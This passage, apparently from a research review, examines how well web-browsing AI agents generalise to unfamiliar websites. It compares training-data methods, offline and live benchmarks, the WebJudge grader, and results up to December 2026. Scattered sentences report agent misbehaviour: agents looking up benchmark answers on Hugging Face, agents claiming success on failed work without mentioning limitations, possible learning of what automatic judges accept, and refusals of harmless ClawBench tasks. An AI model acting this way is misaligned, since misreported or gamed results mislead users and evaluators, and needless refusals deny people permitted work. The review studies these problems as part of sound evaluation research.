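| Qwen2.5-7B, WebArena | 5.2 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Gemma3-4B, WebArena-Lite | 6.7 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Gemma3-4B, WebArena | 2.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebArena-Lite | 16.4 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebArena | 18.0 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 19.2 |

The random subset is the most useful comparison, because it is the same size and comes from the same source. Weasel beat it by five to nine of the 165 tasks on WebArena-Lite, and by only 0.8 to 1.7 points on the full WebArena, which has 812 tasks. Any one of these differences could be due to chance. But Weasel also led on MiniWob, a set of small artificial pages, and on both levels of WorkArena, so it beat the random subset with all three models on all five tests.

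Training on more data sometimes lowered success rates. Training Qwen3-8B on all 52,000 steps with shortened pages cut its success rate from 61.1% to 40.3% on MiniWob and from 35.2% to 15.5% on WorkArena's simpler tasks. Training it on a random 10,000 of those steps left both scores almost unchanged.

Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues found that reasoning written by another model can hurt a model that has already learned its own style of reasoning, so they had Qwen3-8B write new reasoning for each correct action. Training Qwen3-8B took 8.3 hours on Weasel's subset and 7.0 on the random one, while the two runs took equally long for the other two models. This suggests that only the Weasel run used the new reasoning. If so, the choice of steps may not explain all of Weasel's lead over the random subset with Qwen3-8B. The results for the other two models are not affected.

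### Skills instead of whole tasks

Pham-Dinh and colleagues argue that a small model should practise single interactions because errors multiply over a task. They tested ten agents on MiniWeb, their collection of 65 invented websites. The agents completed 62% of tasks that needed one interaction, and their success rate on tasks needing *n* interactions stayed within 3.8 percentage points of 0.62ⁿ. By this formula, they would complete 24% of three-interaction tasks, or 37% if their success rate per interaction rose to 72%.

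The training data came from 52 of the sites. A program mapped the controls on each site, a language model wrote an instruction for one control, and a coding model wrote a script to carry it out with the mouse and keyboard. The researchers kept a recording only if an automatic check failed before the script ran and passed afterwards. Each of the 3,128 recordings cost about $0.04, although six part-time annotators had spent about a month helping to build the sites.

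For comparison, Pham-Dinh and colleagues used InSTA's method to collect the same amount of whole-task data on the same training sites, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on each set. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The untrained planner passes its steps to a second copy of the model, the "executor".

| Agent | MiniWeb's held-out sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
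| Single agent, untrained | 38.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| Single agent, trained on skills | 39.2 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Planner, untrained executor | 45.2 | 30.7 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Planner, executor trained on whole tasks | 47.8 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 23.2 |
| Planner, executor trained on skills | 58.1 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

Without a planner, skill training made the agent worse on all three outside tests. It had learned from the recordings to stop after one interaction, so it often stopped before finishing the task. Preventing it from stopping didn't fix the problem.

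The executor trained on skills did best on every test when paired with a planner, but the planner sometimes added more to the score than the training did. On WebVoyager, the full system beat the untrained single agent by 20.0 points, and 14.4 of those came from adding the planner. On Online-Mind2Web, the planner added 3.9 points and skill training another 12.1.

The executor trained on skills beat the one trained on whole tasks by 10.7 points on Online-Mind2Web, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The lead was similar on MiniWeb's held-out sites, but that test has only 62 tasks, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On the other two tests, the leads of 2.2 and 3.4 points could easily be noise.

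This comparison probably favours skills. The planner gives the executor short instructions, which are what the skill recordings contain, while whole-task recordings prepare a model to work alone. Pham-Dinh and colleagues don't report a single agent trained on whole tasks, which might have done better than the single agent trained on skills. The result is also weak evidence about InSTA's main idea, because they used its collection method on 52 sites rather than on its huge variety of websites.

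The evidence on rare interactions such as dragging is thinner, because MiniWeb has only 17 dragging steps. Agents built for web or computer use passed 9% of them on average and general models passed 18%, a difference of between one and two steps per agent. Pham-Dinh and colleagues suspect that ordinary web training neglects dragging, since the web agents were better at typing. In 72% of the dragging failures, the agent found the right slider or canvas and then went wrong during or just after the movement, so more practice at finding elements would not have helped with those.

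Agents can improve on unfamiliar websites without practising on the live web. Practising on MiniWeb's invented sites helped agents on websites from other sources, and so did practising on VeriEnv's copies of real sites.

### Exploring a few websites thoroughly

InSTA's task writer never opens the websites, so its tasks can require things that a site doesn't offer. A person could complete 75% of the tasks that Llama wrote for a sample of 100 sites. Exploring a site before writing tasks for it should make the tasks more realistic, but it also makes that site familiar to the agent.

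*SynWeaver* (Wang, Hao and Yang, 2026) used a program to click through the five websites of WebArena. The program skipped controls that duplicated one it had already tried, and recorded 559 distinct pages or page states and 794 transitions between them. This map was used to train a model on questions about the sites, such as how a page will change after a given click. That model then proposed tasks, and a stronger model carried them out.

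When the stronger model got stuck, SynWeaver could change both the task and the recording. For example, if a task involved a product review that didn't exist, SynWeaver could rewrite the task to fit the site and delete the steps that no longer made sense. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2025 system Explorer also revises tasks during execution, but it proposes them from the current page without a map of the site.

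SynWeaver's training recordings came from the same five websites as the WebArena test tasks, so its WebArena score measures performance on sites seen in training. Its WebVoyager score measures transfer to other sites. The table compares SynWeaver with SynthAgent, the strongest earlier method in both tests, using Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Training | WebArena (same sites, 226 tasks) | WebVoyager (other sites, 388 tasks) |
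|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| SynthAgent | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| SynWeaver | 19.9% | 27.1% |

SynWeaver gained 13.7 points over the untrained model on WebVoyager, whose sites it had not explored, and 8.0 points on WebArena, whose sites it had. The two tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the smaller gain on WebArena doesn't mean that exploring a site is useless for that site. But knowledge of WebArena's menus can't explain most of the gain on WebVoyager. The model must have learned something more general, perhaps a better way of working through tasks or just the expected format for actions.

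SynWeaver's lead over SynthAgent is less certain, at 7 tasks on WebArena and 18 on WebVoyager. If the two WebVoyager results are independent, a lead of 18 tasks is about 1.5 standard errors, which isn't enough to rule out chance. With another model, InternVL3-8B, SynWeaver's lead on WebArena was only 3 tasks.

Wang and colleagues started every method from the same model, which had already been trained on SynWeaver's questions about the five sites. SynWeaver's lead over SynthAgent therefore reflects its task recordings, while its gain over the untrained model also reflects the training on those questions. SynWeaver used 822 recordings and each other method used 1,000, so a larger training set can't explain its lead.

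How much the crawler explores a training site may affect how well agents perform on that site. SynWeaver did worse than SynthAgent on WebArena's map site with both models, and its crawler recorded only 16 transitions there, compared with 148 to 214 on each of the other four sites. Training on a similar site did not guarantee the best result on a new one. SynWeaver did worse than the best rival on GitHub, although one of its five training sites runs GitLab, a similar service for managing code.

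### What the comparisons hold fixed

All four projects compare agents that start from the same base model, but they control the training data to different degrees.

| Comparison | Amount of training data | Other differences that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web recordings with and without InSTA data | More distinct recordings with InSTA, same number of training updates | The 500-site test comes from InSTA |
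| Weasel's steps and random steps | Same number of steps | New reasoning text, probably for Qwen3-8B only |
| Skills and whole tasks | Same size | The planner's short instructions suit skill data |
| SynWeaver and SynthAgent | 822 and 1,000 recordings | The exploration method and the way tasks were revised |

Weasel's results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B give the clearest comparison, because only the choice of steps appears to differ, and they show a modest benefit. The skills experiment also uses the same size and model throughout, and its largest gains are bigger, but they apply to an agent with a planner.

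In these experiments, the form of the data mattered as well as the number of websites. Qwen3-8B got worse after training on a large set of recordings with another model's reasoning, and Qwen3.5-4B got worse after learning to stop too soon. In both cases, the researchers improved results by reorganising the data or the agent, without collecting recordings from more websites. Weaker models also tend to gain more. Weasel nearly tripled Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on WebArena-Lite but raised Qwen3-8B's by less than a third, so a method that works on a small, old model may do little for a strong, new one.

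Studies conflict on how much variety an agent needs. Trabucco and colleagues saw large gains after adding data from thousands of sites, while SynWeaver doubled a model's success on unfamiliar websites using recordings from only five sites. Both findings could be true if a model must first learn how to act as a web agent, which it can do with data from a few sites, and benefits from variety later. WebGym got better results when training covered more subdomains, which fits this explanation, but that is only one experiment.

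A direct test would train one model on 5,000 recordings from 5,000 websites and another on 5,000 recordings from 50 websites, using the same agent to collect both sets. It would then compare the two models on tasks that people had written for other websites. None of these projects has made that comparison.

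## Do the results hold on live websites?

All the Mind2Web scores for unseen websites come from saved pages, where the agent sees the demonstrator's next page regardless of what it chose. On a live website, the agent has to continue from the page its own actions lead to.

An agent can explore a live website. If it doesn't know whether an unfamiliar airline site puts refundable fares under "Filters" or "Fare options", it can open one menu and then try the other. Mind2Web contains only the pages that the demonstrator visited, so the agent gets a single guess. Offline tests therefore probably underestimate performance on unseen websites in particular, because an agent that already knows a site has less need to explore it.

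Other differences make live websites harder. Mistakes carry over to later steps, and agents encounter the pop-ups that Mind2Web's workers closed before they started recording. Xue and colleagues found that agents took more steps on failed tasks than on completed ones, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into unexpected pop-ups. Offline scores can't show whether the benefits of exploration outweigh these difficulties.

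### Websites change after the recording

By 2025, about two years after the recordings, 47% of the 650 Mind2Web tasks that Xue and colleagues checked either were no longer valid or had an outdated recording. The figure doesn't separate these two problems. If a site has dropped its gift registry, nobody can complete a task that needs it, but if the site has only moved the registry to another menu, the task is still possible and only the recording is outdated.

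A redesign also makes a familiar website partly unseen. Suppose an agent was trained on Delta's site in 2023, and Delta has since replaced the date picker and moved the choice of fare to a separate page. The agent can still use what it learned about Delta's fare names and the rough order of the steps, but it wasn't trained on the new date picker or fare page.

Mind2Web's training and test pages date from the same period, so an agent tested on the cross-task set gets the full benefit of having trained on those websites. On the live web, that benefit should shrink as the sites change. The drop in performance from familiar to new websites is therefore probably larger on the saved pages than it would be for the same agent on the live sites today.

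### The same tasks offline and live

Zheng and colleagues ran 90 tasks both offline and live, 30 from each of Mind2Web's test sets. They updated dates that had passed and replaced tasks that website changes had made impossible, so the offline and live tasks differ slightly. A person watched each live run and stopped actions that might do harm, such as placing an order.

| Agent | Offline, every step right | Offline, one wrong step allowed | Live |
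|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4V with SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4V, with a person finding the elements | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

GPT-4 leads Flan-T5-XL by only four tasks on live sites, which could be due to chance, but SeeAct's lead of 26 tasks is much too large to be chance.

The fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL got more steps right than the prompted GPT-4V on saved pages, but it was the weakest of the four agents on live sites. Two-thirds of the live tasks were on websites it hadn't trained on.

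Zheng and colleagues took their live tasks from Mind2Web's three sets but broke down the results by task length, not by set, so the results don't show how far live success falls on new websites. Flan-T5-XL completed so few tasks that its breakdown by set would have been mostly noise. The results by length do show errors carrying over. Help from a person in finding elements made the most difference on long tasks, where one wrong click can spoil many later steps.

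### A benchmark of live tasks

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks across 136 websites, and most of the tasks come from Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues dropped Mind2Web tasks that were vague, no longer possible, or on websites with strong protection against bots. They then chose tasks that differed from each other as much as possible from those that remained. They also wrote new tasks for sites with heavy traffic.

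They graded the tasks by the number of steps a person needed:

- Easy tasks take up to 5 steps, and there are 83 of them.
- Medium tasks take 6 to 10 steps, and there are 143.
- Hard tasks take 11 or more, and there are 74.

When a task stops working, Xue and colleagues plan to replace it with a new one of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years may not come from the same tasks.

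Each task starts at a given web address, and the researchers told the agents not to use Google. They had found that agents could use search to bypass the websites in WebVoyager, an older live benchmark with 15 sites. They built a simple agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web it solved 22%, including nearly half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones. A high WebVoyager score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can navigate an unfamiliar site.

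### Judging a live run

There is no recording to match on a live website, so someone or something has to decide whether the agent succeeded. People are slow and expensive. Xue and colleagues therefore built WebJudge, which uses a language model in three stages:

1. The model reads the task and lists its key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the city and the minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot from the run and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Only screenshots at or above a set score go forward.
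3. It reads the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides between success and failure.

WebJudge's second stage addresses weaknesses in two earlier judges. One used only the last screenshot and missed earlier events, while the other used every screenshot and performed poorly on long runs. WebJudge also doesn't use the agent's closing message, because agents sometimes describe results they didn't achieve.

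With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with human reviewers on 85.7% of runs, averaged over six agents. Its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 points. This gap is smaller than the 14.3% disagreement rate because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. For Operator, an OpenAI agent, the published rates imply that WebJudge passed about 20 runs that people had failed and failed about 29 that people had passed.

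Those 29 were about 16% of Operator's real successes. If WebJudge rejected the same share of a perfect agent's successes, that agent would score about 84%. So although WebJudge was accurate enough to rank the agents of 2025, it may not be accurate enough to rank much better ones.

The measured success rate also depends on which model the judge uses. Human evaluators gave Operator a success rate of 61.3%. WebJudge gave 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o, although the runs and the judge's three stages were the same.

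### Results in 2025

Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. In human evaluation on Online-Mind2Web, Operator completed 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. Three other agents scored between 28.0% and 30.0%, no better than SeeAct, an agent from early 2024 that scored 30.7%.

Task length explained much of the difficulty. Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4%, so the best agents could do short tasks on most of these sites.

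Operator's behaviour shows why exploration matters. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and hard tasks could take it up to 44 minutes. It often rechecked the requirements and corrected filters it had set wrongly or missed. On saved pages, most of those extra steps would have counted as errors. Problems with filters and sorting still accounted for 57.7% of its failures, compared with 19.6% for going to the wrong part of a site. Xue and colleagues also saw it overlook unusual features found on only one site, where experience of other websites helps least.

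### Scores up to December 2026

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, set out to test models under standard conditions on nine benchmarks, including Online-Mind2Web. In October 2025, the leaderboard's top score on Online-Mind2Web was 42.3%, well below Operator's result from months earlier.

This doesn't mean that agents had got worse. Operator is a complete product built for using a browser, whereas Kapoor and colleagues connected general models to a browser through one of two existing programs, SeeAct or Browser Use. They point out that the choice of program strongly affects accuracy and cost. They also didn't run Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models they had, on this benchmark.

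Ai2, the research institute behind the first MolmoWeb, announced three new open agents in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (2026). The largest scored 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge, according to Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), an AI-written summary of the announcement. The table lists this score alongside other results on the benchmark.

| Agent | Reported | Success | Conditions |
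|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2025 | 61.3% | Judged by people |
| Top of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | October 2025 | 42.3% | General model in SeeAct or Browser Use |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 2026 | 35.3% | One attempt per task |
| MolmoWeb 2, 4 billion parameters | December 2026 | 60.3% | Judged by GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | December 2026 | 65.8% | Apparently the same judge |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | December 2026 | 70.7% | Apparently the same judge |
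| MolmoWeb 2, 27 billion parameters | December 2026 | 75.3% | Judged by GPT-6 Luna |

If all the December 2026 scores cover 300 tasks, MolmoWeb 2's 4.6-point lead over GLM-5.3-Flash could be due to chance, but its 9.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 probably isn't. Claude Opus 4.6 is also an old model, and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, so 75.3% isn't necessarily the limit of what agents can do on these websites.

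Comparisons between the older and newer rows are much less reliable. Operator leads MolmoWeb 2's smallest model by one point, but switching the model that WebJudge uses changed Operator's score by more than 13 points.

The number of attempts matters just as much. According to Ai2's *MolmoWeb 8B*, the first MolmoWeb completed 35.3% of tasks in one attempt, but at least one of four attempts succeeded on 60.5%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 35.3% chance, four attempts would have raised the success rate to about 82%, so the agent must have failed repeatedly on many of the same tasks. Those tasks might involve unfamiliar websites, but they might also be long or on sites that block the agent.

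Some researchers also leave out websites that block agents. The study that trained agents on recreated websites excluded 80 of the 300 tasks for this reason. An agent that completed 165 of the other 220 would score 75% if the blocked tasks were left out and 55% if they counted as failures. Both scores are defensible, since the first measures how well the agent uses the sites it can reach and the second is closer to what a user would experience.

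Live testing also gives agents new ways to cheat. Kapoor and colleagues found agents in logs from other benchmarks on their leaderboard that searched Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for the benchmark they were being tested on and looked up the answers.

### Why one test is nearly solved and another is not

Two sets of results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), three models score 98% on 52 tasks in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and the company says other public browser benchmarks are also near saturation. WebVoyager fits that description, with a top score of 98.5% listed by Steel, a company that compiles benchmark results.

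*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday online tasks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of them, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sixty-eight of the tasks were not completed by any model.

| | Artificial Analysis | ClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Editing office documents | Purchases, bookings, job applications and other forms |
| Websites | Microsoft's online office programs | 144 live sites |
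| Scoring | A program checks the saved file and gives partial credit | A language model passes or fails the whole task |
| Time limit | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Strongest models | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 |

The most obvious difference is that no model appears in both tests. Those in ClawBench date from early 2026 or before. Newer models would probably do better on ClawBench, but the office results can't show how much better.

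Partial credit also raises scores. An agent that fills in 19 of 20 form fields correctly might get 95% under scoring like Artificial Analysis' and zero under ClawBench's. Zhang and colleagues chose the stricter rule because an application that has one wrong field or is never submitted may be worthless to the user.

The websites also differ in how familiar they are to the models, which matters more for generalisation. Microsoft's office programs are among the best-documented software, and models have very probably read their manuals. An agent that scores 98% there has shown that it can click and type precisely from screenshots alone. Artificial Analysis found that five of the models it checked lost no points to clicking, typing or saving errors, and that misread values caused most of the losses. These results don't show that the agents can handle a site they know nothing about.

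ClawBench comes closer to testing generalisation across live websites, because it uses hardly any site twice. Its tasks also change something on the website, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web as mostly tests of finding information. People first completed each task and identified the request that would finalise it. When an agent sends that request, ClawBench records its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site, to avoid real orders and applications. All earlier steps happen on the real website.

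Many of ClawBench's failures had little to do with an unfamiliar layout, though:

- Websites blocked agents as bots. The researchers had removed tasks that required a phone code or an identity check, but other defences remained.
- Some models refused harmless requests because the action had real consequences.
- Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation page and then didn't press the button.
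- GPT-5.4 gave up early. It averaged only 13 browser actions and other tool calls per task, while most of the other models made between 42 and 86.
- GLM-5 ran out of time on 69 tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more tool calls on the tasks it failed (a median of 120) than on those it completed (64), often because it kept retrying when a bot check blocked it. All eight models used the same program, OpenClaw, and Zhang and colleagues warn that different software could change the scores.

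They also conclude from uneven results across subject areas that agents don't yet transfer uniformly between everyday domains, but the evidence is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 50% in finance is three tasks out of six, and its 11% in software development is two out of 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent may also do badly in a domain because its sites block bots more often, rather than because the agent lacks experience there.

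The choice of judge is a smaller concern here. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also had the best score, but human reviewers gave that model 34.6%, slightly more than the judge did. They gave 8.5% to GPT-5.4.

Even near-perfect agents often don't report their own failures. In the office tests, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Such an error would be hard to notice on an unfamiliar website, where the user may not know what the right result looks like either.

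### Live benchmarks have no seen and unseen sets

Online-Mind2Web, WebVoyager and ClawBench each have a single set of tasks and no training set, so they provide no way to tell which websites are new to an agent. Mind2Web's labels don't solve this problem, because most current agents have trained on many websites outside its training set.

Two agents could therefore both score 75% on the benchmark if one completed 75% of tasks on familiar and unfamiliar sites alike, and the other completed 90% on the two-thirds of sites it had practised on and 45% on the rest. A user with an obscure website would do far better with the first agent.

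Le Fil IA reports that MolmoWeb 2's developers improved it through reinforcement learning on real websites, with a model judging each attempt. The first MolmoWeb's training tasks deliberately included sites from Online-Mind2Web. If MolmoWeb 2's tasks did too, part of its 75.3% score reflects practice on the test sites. The agent may also have learned what automatic judges tend to accept, since one judge supplied its rewards and another graded its test.

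If an agent's training sites are public, researchers could sort Online-Mind2Web's 136 websites into those the agent had trained on and those it hadn't, and report a score for each group. The sites an agent has trained on are often popular and may be easier, so researchers would also need to run a second agent that had trained on neither group and compare the two agents' gaps in score. With 150 tasks in each group and success rates around 75%, the standard error of the difference between one agent's two scores would be about 5 points. That is small enough to detect a drop as large as the one Flan-T5-XL showed in 2023, but not one of 5 or 6 points. Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2's training data along with the models, so outsiders could start with that agent.
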